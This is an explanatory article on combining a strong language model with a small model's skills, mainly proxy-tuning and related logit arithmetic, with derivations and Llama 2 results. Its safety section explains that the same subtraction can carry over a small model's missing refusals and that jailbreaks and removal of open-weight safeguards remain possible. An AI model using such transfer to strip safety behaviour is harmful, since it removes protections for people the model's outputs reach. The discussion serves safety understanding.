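# Combining a strong language model with a weaker model's skills, and what it means for safety

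## What it means to combine a strong model with a weaker model's skill

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Bigger models usually know more and solve harder problems, but they cost far more to train, so researchers often try out a new skill on a small model first, such as long step-by-step reasoning, writing code, or refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have several ways to transfer such a skill to a larger model without putting it through the same training, including proxy-tuning, weak-to-strong distillation, activation steering and model merging. Most of these methods compare a small model that has the skill with the same small model without it, then apply the difference to the large one.

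Combining models this way is attractive mostly because it saves money. It also matters for AI safety, because the skill can be good conduct as well as arithmetic, and a method that adds good conduct to a model may also be able to remove it.

### How a language model produces text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of "learning", which can be a single token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

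At each step the model computes a raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out. For a token i with logit z(i), the probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary.

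Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three words, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", and after "The cat sat on the" the model gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If we add 2 to the logit of "sofa" only, its probability rises to about 71% and that of "mat" falls to about 26%. Adding 2 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

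The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest version of this loop, which always picks the most likely token; many systems instead draw one at random according to the probabilities. A thousand-token answer takes a thousand rounds, and each chosen token becomes part of the input to every later round, so a small change to the logits early on can lead to a very different answer.

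A language model computes logits from the incoming text through many layers of arithmetic. The layers use weights, which are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every input. The numbers the layers compute along the way are called activations, and they differ with every text.

### What training supplies and what it costs

Pretraining starts with random weights and a vast collection of documents, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of language, facts and methods, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

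Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, usually from human experts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a question about how to write to a professor about a late assignment, where people should prefer a polite explanation to the advice to say you were busy. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace human judgment with an automatic check of the answer, and this has become a main way of improving reasoning.

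Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that reinforcement learning gives a model no new knowledge or reasoning ability, and only makes it more reliable at following routes to a correct answer that the base model could already find. They distinguish latent capabilities, which a good prompt or a change to the model's activations can bring out, from absent ones, which only training can supply. Bringing out a latent capability is called elicitation. It matters in practice, because a model that solves a problem nearly every time is much more useful than one that solves it once in fifty tries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that recent capability gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from size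 alone.

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training is only part of that cost, but reinforcement learning requires the model to generate very many long answers, each of which is expensive for a large model. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Allspark* that even a preliminary test of a training recipe becomes costly at this scale, which limits what laboratories with modest budgets can try. Outsiders can't train a closed model unless its owner sells fine-tuning as a service, because they don't have the weights. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) give the cost and the lack of access as the reasons for their method, which tunes a small model and carries over what the tuning changed to a larger one.

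### The difference between two small models

A contrast pair consists of a small base model and a post-trained version of it. The target model is the larger model that is to gain the skill. Both models in the pair are usually weaker overall than the target, so the target would lose more than it gained by copying either one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* that subtracting the base model from the post-trained one avoids this problem. The subtraction cancels whatever the two small models share, including their limited knowledge, and leaves the direction in which training moved the small model. The target can move in that direction and keep its own knowledge.

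If someone post-trained the large model, its new logits would equal its old logits plus whatever the training changed. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) starts from this near-trivial identity, then approximates the unknown change in the large model with the known change in a small model's logits before and after post-training. The method works to the extent that training would have changed the large model in the same way as the small one. This isn't guaranteed, because a small model may learn to correct mistakes that the large one never makes.

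Subtraction also cancels only what the two versions of the small model share. If training on mathematics made the model terser or more likely to guess, the difference includes those changes along with the mathematical skill.

Yu and colleagues also build pairs without extra training. One pair consists of two base models of different sizes, and another consists of two copies of a single model, one given a correct hint and the other a wrong hint. The same pair can also serve several targets. In *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models (a parameter is a single weight) to improve targets with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. The pair guided each target's answers, and the target then trained on the answers that passed a check.

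### Four routes and the access they need

Balasubramanian and colleagues sort existing methods by whether they apply the difference to weights, outputs or activations. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) covers collaboration between models more broadly. It sorts methods by the access each one needs, and adds the exchange of written text. It also lists routing, where a system picks which model should answer, but routing moves no skill into the target. Together, the two schemes give four places where a skill can be transferred: weights, outputs, activations and written text.

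| Route | What reaches the target model | Access to the target model | What the models must share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logits | A change to the next-token scores, at every token | Its logits, while it runs | A vocabulary |
| Activations | A steering vector, meaning a direction added to the activations | Its internal activations, to read and to change | Enough internal structure for a map from one model to the other |
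| Weights | A weight difference, added once | Its weights | Usually an architecture and a pretrained ancestor |
| Text | Written reasoning or advice | A way to insert text before it answers | A written language |

Combining logits requires a common vocabulary because the sums only make sense if entry number 5,000, for example, is the same token in all three models. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* avoids this problem by doing the arithmetic over bytes, the units in which computers store all text. Closed models are also difficult to use because many services return only text, or the probabilities of a few top tokens. Liu and colleagues applied a limited version of the method to GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, using its five most likely tokens at each step. The method also slows generation because three models have to process every token. In Yang and colleagues' implementation,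 adding the pair cut the output of one graphics card from 5,600 tokens a second to 2,400. The slowdown should shrink as the target grows relative to the pair.

Activations are harder to access from outside because, in practice, someone has to run the target model on their own machines. A small model's activations also have a different number of dimensions from a large one's, so a direction from the small model has to be translated before it can be used in the large one.

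Merging weights has the great advantage of producing a single model, with no extra computation at each token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, identify a shared pretrained starting point as the most important condition for merging. But the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model do not line up with those of a 14-billion-parameter one, so they cannot simply be added together. Merging therefore works mostly between models of the same size, and it is the approach least suited to combining a small model's skill with a larger model.

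Combining models through text also differs from the other methods in that it involves no subtraction. The trained small model writes text, and the target model reads it. Feng, Ding and colleagues suggest that much of the research works at this level because it needs only an ordinary interface to a closed model and people can read what passes between the models, though one model's errors pass along too. In *PreciseCoder* (2026), researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair code with small, precise edits, then placed its written reasoning into other models as if they had produced it themselves. In the small model's own untrained base, the reasoning alone recovered 73% of the gain in correct repairs and 60% of the gain in precision, and it reduced the average edit from 13.7 lines to 6.5. Larger models that were already better at getting repairs right also learned to edit more precisely,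 so they gained a habit more than an ability. The experiment did require more than ordinary access, since it used an interface that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reasoning.

No method of combining models is guaranteed to improve performance. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 collaboration methods, mostly on groups of similar-sized models, and found improvements over the individual models in 61.0% of settings.

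### Distillation and weak-to-strong generalisation

One better-known technique that looks similar is distillation, in which a strong teacher trains a weak student to reproduce its outputs. The student gains some of the teacher's ability and costs much less to run. For example, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family learned from a 235-billion-parameter one. Distillation needs a teacher at least as capable as the student, and the developer of the world's best model has no such teacher. Using a weaker model as the teacher may pull the student down to its level. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues train a strong student on the difference between the members of a contrast pair. Distillation therefore differs from the methods above in what the student learns from, not in whether the student is trained.

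Weak-to-strong generalisation also has a weak model training a strong one, but it passes on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, meant it as a stand-in for a future problem: humans may one day have to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves, and here a weak model plays the human. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, let it label fresh examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. Then they measured the "performance gap recovered":

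PGR = (strong student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 using a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they added a term that rewarded the strong model for confident predictions. They recovered much less on the task closest to real safety work, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

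Burns and colleagues argue that a strong student can outperform its weaker supervisor because it already represents the task well from pretraining, so the weak labels only need to elicit that ability. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this with a theorem showing that, in an idealised setting, training on weak labels brings out features the strong model had already learned. This explanation also makes the result less encouraging. Burns and colleagues concede that their strong models had read a great deal of human-level work during pretraining, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out.

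Later work has raised the scores without settling how well the results generalize. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 on a pair of small open models, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working on their own for five more days, reached 0.97. The best method still scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but it produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

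### Safety training, jailbreaks and double use

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Like the rest of post-training, it uses examples and rewards, in this case examples of good refusals and rewards for safe answers. A jailbreak is any way of getting a safety-trained model to comply anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that jailbreaking had become harder by early 2026, but that users could still sometimes succeed just by rewording a request. Developers therefore combine safety training with other safeguards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this approach as "defence-in-depth", layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

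Models learn to refuse in post-training, so a contrast pair's difference can include refusal along with other learned behaviors. Liu and colleagues took the difference between the chat and base versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and applied it to the 70-billion-parameter base model. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 9.6% to 32.0%. On a test that invites the model to continue a list of hateful statements, the share of toxic outputs fell from 67.4% to zero. The same pair and operation produced both changes, without any need to separate arithmetic skill from the avoidance of toxic output.

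That operation is the same whether the difference represents arithmetic, long reasoning, refusal or the lack of refusal. A developer could use it to give a large model safety behaviour that only a small model has learned. Someone else could use it to transfer a small model's lack of safety behaviour, and researchers have shown that this can work. The same transfer could happen by accident if training the small model for a useful skill weakened its refusals. The concern also applies to methods that don't combine logits. *Among Us* (2026) tests collaboration that includes malicious models, through routing, text, logits and weights.

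Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the most exposed because they give full access to all four routes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their safeguards are easier to remove, that developers cannot recall them after release, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. When a model's refusals fail, a company that hosts its own model can still filter requests and watch for misuse, but a person running a downloaded copy can leave those protections out.

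## Proxy-tuning with a small tuned model

Proxy-tuning is the plainest form of logit arithmetic, and later methods for borrowing long reasoning or safety from a small model start from the same formula. Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and tested it on Meta's Llama 2 models. At every token, a program runs three models on the same text and combines their logits:

p = softmax(z_target + z_tuned − z_untuned)

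Here z_target holds the target model's logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the other two terms hold the small model's logits after and before tuning.

### One step worked by hand

Take the three-word vocabulary from the previous section again, with the text "The cat sat on the".

| | mat | sofa | roof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target's logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned small model's logits | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
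| Untuned small model's logits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Target + tuned − untuned | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Target's probabilities alone | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Probabilities after the sum | 17% | 77% | 6% |

Tuning lowered the small model's logit for "mat" by 1 and raised its logit for "sofa" by 1.5. Adding the same changes to the target's logits raises the probability of "sofa" from 24% to 77%. The program then picks a word, adds it to the text, and passes the longer text to all three models. The small models therefore score text that the combination has written, which may be quite unlike anything they would write themselves.

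Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same formula also reads

p ∝ p_target × (p_tuned / p_untuned)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since a final rescaling has to make the results sum to one. In the example, tuning moved the small model's probability for "sofa" from 23% to 74%, a ratio of about 3.2, and its probability for "mat" from 63% to 16%, a ratio of about 0.26. Multiplying the target's 24% and 67% by those ratios and rescaling gives 77% and 17% again.

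A user can also multiply the difference by a guidance strength, α, before adding it. In the example, the probability of "sofa" is 51% with α = 0.5 and 96% with α = 2. Liu and colleagues kept α at 1 in their main experiments, so they didn't need to tune it.

### DExperts and contrastive decoding

Before proxy-tuning, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the same formula to control the tone of GPT-2. It added the logits of one model, called the expert, and subtracted those of another, called the anti-expert. The anti-expert, unlike the untuned model that proxy-tuning subtracts, was trained on about 160,000 online comments that human raters had marked as toxic. The expert was trained on 1.4 million non-toxic ones.

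They then had their largest GPT-2 model continue 10,000 harmless prompts, 25 times each. On its own, it wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts. With a pair of the smallest GPT-2 models and α = 2, the rate fell to 11.8%. A pair as large as the target did no better, at 12.8%. Most of the reduction came from subtracting the toxic model, which lowered the rate to 19.1% even without adding an expert. The non-toxic expert writing alone still had a rate of 46.4%. The text became less fluent, especially with the small pair. Only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics card were enough to match the best earlier method.

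Liu, Sap and colleagues also trained a pair of models, one on positive film reviews and one on negative ones. GPT-2 continued neutral prompts positively about half the time. Adding the pair's difference with α = 3.2 raised this to 94%, and adding it with α = −3.2 lowered it to 4%. The user could therefore steer GPT-2 in either direction with the same pair by changing the sign of α. The same arithmetic applies to a pair that differs in safety, where changing the sign could cause harm.

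Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model from a large one and doesn't use a tuned model. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) observed that large models repeat themselves and drift off topic, and that small models do so even more. They therefore scored each token by log p_large − log p_small, which favours what the large model has learned and the small one hasn't. In tests that included a pair of models with 13 billion and 125 million parameters, human judges preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from a standard sampling method.

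But the raw score can favour nonsensical tokens that both models consider very unlikely. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion. The ratio is so large that "NetMessage" got the highest score. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most likely token.

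The terms of the proxy-tuning formula can be grouped in two ways, without changing the sum, to show its link to each of its ancestors, DExperts and contrastive decoding. Written as z_target + (z_tuned − z_untuned), it is DExperts, a large model plus what tuning changed in a small one. Written as z_tuned + (z_target − z_untuned), it is a small tuned model plus what extra size adds to a base model, which is the difference that contrastive decoding uses. The second grouping helps show where the method fails.

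### The log-ratio as a reward

Nothing so far explains why a change in one model should be any use to another. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, supplied a justification for the same formula, which they named emulated fine-tuning. They treat fine-tuning as a trade-off in which the model earns a reward for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from its base model. For a prompt x and a complete answer y, training looks for the distribution p that maximises

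E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

The first term is the average reward of the answers that p produces. The second uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how much each unit of movement costs. This problem has an exact solution:

p*(y | x) = p_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove that p* is optimal, we rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is p = p*.

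Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ p*(y | x) / p_base(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cannot affect which answer is better. The remaining term is the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability for the answer to the base model's. Anyone who has both versions of a small model can therefore compute a reward for any answer, called an implicit reward, without seeing the reward that the developer used.

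The next step is to hand that reward to a different base model. If we maximise the small pair's reward while penalising movement away from the large base model, the same solution gives

p(y | x) ∝ p_large(y | x) × p_tuned(y | x) / p_untuned(y | x)

This is the proxy-tuning formula applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Setting the guidance strength α to 2 corresponds to halving the penalty for diverging from the large base model.

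The derivation does not show that the small model's reward is a good one for the large model. Only experiments can show that. The derivation works for any two models that share a vocabulary and give every token some probability, because we can always define a reward as the log-ratio of their probabilities, and the tuned model is then optimal for that reward. It would work just as well if tuning had made the small model worse.

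### From whole answers to single tokens

Even if the reward is right, applying it one token at a time is an approximation. Sampling exactly from the formula for whole answers would require an infeasible sum over every possible answer, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities at each token instead.

What is the log-ratio at a single token, then? Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that for an optimally tuned model it satisfies

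β log [ p*(token) / p_base(token) ] = r + V(after) − V(before)

Here r is any reward for the token itself, and V is the value of the text so far, roughly the expected reward from there to the end of the answer. A token scores well if it raises the expected reward from the rest of the answer. This is useful because the two small models give guidance at every step, not only when the answer is finished.

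But these are the small model's prospects. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) derived the ideal correction to a model's logits under the same kind of objective in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. For each candidate token, the correction is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over that same base model's continuations. A different base model continues differently, so it needs a different correction even if the reward is the same. Suppose tuning taught a small model to avoid a short algebraic route to a solution because it usually makes a mistake halfway. The difference in logits would then push the large model away from that route too, although the large model could have finished it.

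### Whether the reward carries over between sizes

The method therefore relies on the assumption that tuning would change the large model much as it changed the small one. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) makes this assumption explicit, describing logit arithmetic as using the shift between a small model's two versions to approximate the large model's shift.

The most direct evidence in favour comes from *Cross-model Control* (2024), which compared logits before and after fine-tuning in different language models and found the shifts "remarkably similar". Its researchers used this similarity to train a tiny model that only alters another model's logits. They trained it alongside one large model with frozen weights, then attached it to others. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) adds some indirect support, finding that changing the training data generally affects small and large models similarly,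 even when one used 175 times as much computing power as the other. The similarity broke down in some settings where the small model was much smaller still, so there is probably a limit to how small the tuned model can be and still be useful.

The reward itself may also be unreliable. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from a small scoring layer on top of the model's internal activations. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons between better and worse answers, using six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. When they paraphrased or translated the answers, the implicit rewards were usually worse than the explicit ones at telling good answers from bad. Training an implicit reward to favour one answer may not raise the reward for a paraphrase of it, and may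 even lower it. This matters for proxy-tuning because a large model has its own way of phrasing things. However, the implicit rewards did at least as well as the explicit ones on mathematics and code, so they seem to struggle more with unfamiliar wording than with unfamiliar subjects.

In a more encouraging experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. On new networks, its implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle than for an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but the model could not write out a single valid cycle. If a small model can recognise correct answers that it cannot produce, its reward could in principle help a larger model that can produce them.

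### What emulated fine-tuning found

Mitchell and colleagues used their method partly as a research tool. It separates the base model from the effect of tuning, so they could vary the size of the model used for each independently. In their example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place but lacks the fact itself. The large base model contains the fact but may answer with a year, because it hasn't learned to answer the question asked. Combining the two models produces the right city.

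The comparison covered three families of models, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, using everyday requests and questions about science and history. Combining a large base model with small-scale tuning achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large tuned model had over a small one. The reverse combination, a small base model with large-scale tuning, mostly made answers more helpful. This fits the common view that models get their knowledge from pretraining and their way of answering from post-training.

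GPT-4 assigned the scores, which is a weak point. GPT-4 and paid human raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers then carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them, so the human raters may have been less reliable than GPT-4.

The "NetMessage" problem can affect this method too, because the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small one's can become very large for rare tokens. Filtering out the adjustments to unlikely tokens helped only slightly, reducing factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer with the mildest filter, and stricter filters increased them to about 0.35. Much of the lost speed can be recovered by having the small tuned model draft several tokens on its own, after which the other two models check the whole draft at once. With eight-token drafts, this raised the speed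 from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens a second on everyday requests without changing the output.

### The Llama 2 experiments

Liu and colleagues put the formula through standard benchmarks, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair from the previous section to guide the base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Because Meta had also released chat versions of the two larger models, they could compare the combination with real post-training at full size. They reported how much of the gap it closed:

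gap closed = (combination − untuned target) / (directly tuned target − untuned target)

Proxy-tuning closed an average of 91% of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter target and 88% for the 70-billion-parameter one across five tests. Much stronger models have since replaced these, but the study remains the reference point for the method. The table gives the study's results for the larger target and the share of the gap closed on each test.

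| Test | 7B chat model alone | 70B untuned | 70B with the 7B pair | 70B tuned directly | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm: open-ended requests, % of answers preferred to an older model's | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM: arithmetic word problems, % correct | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen: continuing a list of hateful statements, % toxic | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
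| TruthfulQA: questions that invite a common misconception, multiple choice, % correct | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA: written answers, % both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

The safety result is the clearest. The 13-billion-parameter model's toxic output on ToxiGen also fell, from 70.4% to 0.1%, and where the base models had added another hateful line, the combination declined and explained why. But the small chat model already scored zero on its own, so this test couldn't show any benefit from the large model's better understanding.

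The average overstates how well proxy-tuning works on word problems. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 32.0% with the pair and 51.8% after direct tuning, so nearly half of the gain from direct tuning was missing. The high average comes largely from the other tests, where the untuned model did badly because it often failed to answer at all. When asked to name famous actors who had started out on Broadway, the 13-billion-parameter base model repeated the question and then printed the same line until it ran out of space. Any method that gets a base model to answer properly will close most of a gap like that.

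The first column gives a stricter comparison. By the formula above, using the 7-billion-parameter chat model in place of the 70-billion-parameter model would already "close" about 76% of the gap on average, and about 87% for the 13-billion-parameter target. The published figures for proxy-tuning are 88% and 91%, so combining the models added only about 12 and 4 percentage points, much less than those figures imply. The combination still beat the small chat model in every case but one, where it trailed by 0.1 points. If we measure from the small model's score, as Burns and colleagues do with "performance gap recovered", proxy-tuning recovered 31% of the gap on word problems.

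Surprisingly, the combination beat direct tuning on TruthfulQA's written answers. Its answers were true 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the large chat model, and only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage a model's knowledge by changing its weights, which proxy-tuning leaves alone. That is plausible, but on this test the small chat model also received a standing instruction to be honest and to admit when it doesn't know something, and the two base models did not. The difference in logits therefore included the effect of that instruction as well as the effect of tuning.

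As Liu and colleagues raised the guidance strength α from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of true answers kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. They attribute the drop in informative answers to too much tuning making a model more inclined to decline to answer.

### Specialised pairs, and the failure on code

For arithmetic, a small model trained on math may work better in proxy-tuning than a general chat model. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model directly on about 7,500 word problems with worked solutions, which brought it to 40.6%. Proxy-tuning with this model raised the 70-billion-parameter model to 53.9%, compared with 67.9% when the large model was trained directly on the same problems. This closed 76% of the gap between the untuned and directly trained large models, up from 53% with the chat model. On trivia questions, proxy-tuning scored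 62.7% and direct training 63.1%.

The specialist had learned to write its final answer after four hash signs, a habit found only in its training examples. More than 99.7% of the combination's answers did the same, so the method can carry over a format that the target would almost never produce by itself. But an answer in the right format can still be wrong. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The 13-billion-parameter base model answered $16. With the chat pair, it worked through the steps and reached the right answer, $18. When it was combined with the specialist pair instead, it followed the training format but wrote that 13 − 28 = 15 and answered $30.

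People who have access to the weights can get better results with LoRA, a widely used technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. On the 70-billion-parameter model, LoRA scored 75.3% on trivia and 63.0% on word problems, well ahead of proxy-tuning on both. Proxy-tuning takes less training time, since training with LoRA took about 15 times as long as fully training the small specialist.

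Proxy-tuning did worst on code. Here the tuned model was Code Llama, which Meta made by further training the 7-billion-parameter base model on large amounts of code, especially Python. The scores are the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passed the tests.

| | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B untuned | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B with the 7B pair | 65.7 | 42.8 |
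| 13B tuned directly | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B untuned | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B with the 7B pair | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B tuned directly | 89.2 | 67.6 |

The pair improved both large target models, but in three of four cases the result was worse than the small code model alone.

Liu and colleagues explain this by regrouping the terms, so that the combination equals the small code model plus the difference between a large and a small general-purpose base model. That difference represents what general pretraining gains from scale, which they suggest is of little use to a model already specialised in code. On general questions, the same difference consists largely of extra knowledge, which a chat model can use. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but it fits the other results. Code Llama's extra training gave it expertise that the general base models lacked, whereas chat tuning mostly changed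 how a model presents knowledge it already has. So proxy-tuning seems to work best when the large model has the knowledge and the small pair adjusts how it answers.

### Which tokens change

If that is right, the pair should mainly change the tokens that set the direction of an answer. Liu and colleagues checked this by comparing the 13-billion-parameter base model's probabilities with those of the combination, token by token. In word problems, they looked at intermediate equations such as "16 − 3 = 13", where the model has to decide what to calculate on the left side and the right side follows from it. The pair raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right, so it helped more with planning the steps than with working out the results.

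On TruthfulQA, the tokens whose probability rose most were words like "There", "While", "several", "provide" and "common". They usually appeared in phrases used to question a false premise or decline to answer, such as "There is no scientific", "I cannot provide" and "is a common myth". Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style, and adds little knowledge.

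The pair also changed the base model's top choice for only a minority of tokens: 13.5% in word problems, 17.3% in open-ended requests, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. Changes were most frequent at the start of an answer, which makes sense, since the opening commits the model to an explanation or a refusal. Liu and colleagues report that running the pair for only the first few tokens to save time has limited success, because the base model tends to fall back into endless repetition.

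### GPT-3.5 with five log-probabilities

All of these targets were open-weight models, so every logit was available. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on the closed GPT-3.5, they had log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. The interface also could not continue a half-written answer, so they could steer only one token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where only the tokens A, B, C and D matter.

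The skill here was knowledge of recent events. GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and the 3,531 questions came from news sites between June 2022 and December 2023. To make the tuned model, Liu and colleagues searched for ten articles on each question and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them. This test is easier than real use, because the small model was trained on articles chosen for the test questions.

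Training raised the small model's score from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the difference between the tuned and untuned small models' outputs to GPT-3.5's log-probabilities raised GPT-3.5's score from 54.2% to 56.5%. This gain is statistically significant, even though both small models were much weaker than GPT-3.5. But it is only about a quarter of the small model's own gain. So facts can be transferred through the logits, though apparently with more loss than style or format.

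Liu, Sap and colleagues had done something similar in 2021 with a small version of GPT-3, whose interface returned the top 100 log-probabilities, enough to steer whole passages. Their pair reduced the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 51.5% to 11.1%. How well proxy-tuning works on a closed model thus depends heavily on what its owner reveals. Many services let users add a fixed number to the logit of any token, and Cohen and colleagues used this to improve models on mathematics and reasoning tests. A fixed adjustment can favour a format or discourage rambling, but unlike a contrast pair's, it cannot change in response to the text.

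### Other vocabularies and better-matched pairs

In the Llama 2 experiments, the pair and the targets came from the same family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* reports a harder test. Its method does the arithmetic over bytes, so it can combine models from different developers. The paper used a 1-billion-parameter pair from OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, to guide Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On word problems, the base model scored 55.3%, the small tuned model 51.9%, and the combination 76.6%. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the scores were 27.8%, 35.2% and 59.5%.

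These results are more impressive than the earlier ones because the combination beat both of its parts by more than 20 points. The base model was also given five worked examples before each word problem, which showed the answer format, so format alone is unlikely to explain the gain. But on open-ended requests, the combination scored 33.5%, the same as the small tuned model. The larger model's knowledge evidently helped with problems that have a right answer but didn't measurably improve the style of chat replies.

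Other work tries to improve the pair itself. *CPT* (2024), short for Consistent Proxy Tuning, points out that developers train the small model to give good answers alone but then use it as one term in a sum. CPT instead includes the other two models in the training and adjusts the small model's weights so that the sum gives the right answer. This lets the training focus on the target's own mistakes.

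The drawback is that training now needs the large model's logits repeatedly for every example, which is expensive if the model's owner charges for each request. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, reduced the cost by querying the large model on about 1% of the training examples, chosen to be as varied as possible. They fitted a statistical model to the outputs and used its predictions for the other examples, querying the large model again only when a prediction was too uncertain. Average accuracy across several language benchmarks rose from 55.92% for the pretrained models to 86.85%, with 1.38% of the requests that Consistent Proxy Tuning needs. The method also clearly outperformed pairs trained without any access to the large model. However, a pair trained for one large model may not work with several others as an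 ordinary pair can.

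## ThinkLogit and borrowed long reasoning

In Liu and colleagues' tests, proxy-tuning mostly transferred a way of answering, which often depends on a few early tokens. A reasoning model works on a problem for thousands of tokens, trying an approach, finding an error, going back, and checking the new result before it answers. To transfer this with the same arithmetic, the small pair has to keep steering the large model long after the opening, and at points nobody can predict, because backtracking only helps once something has gone wrong.

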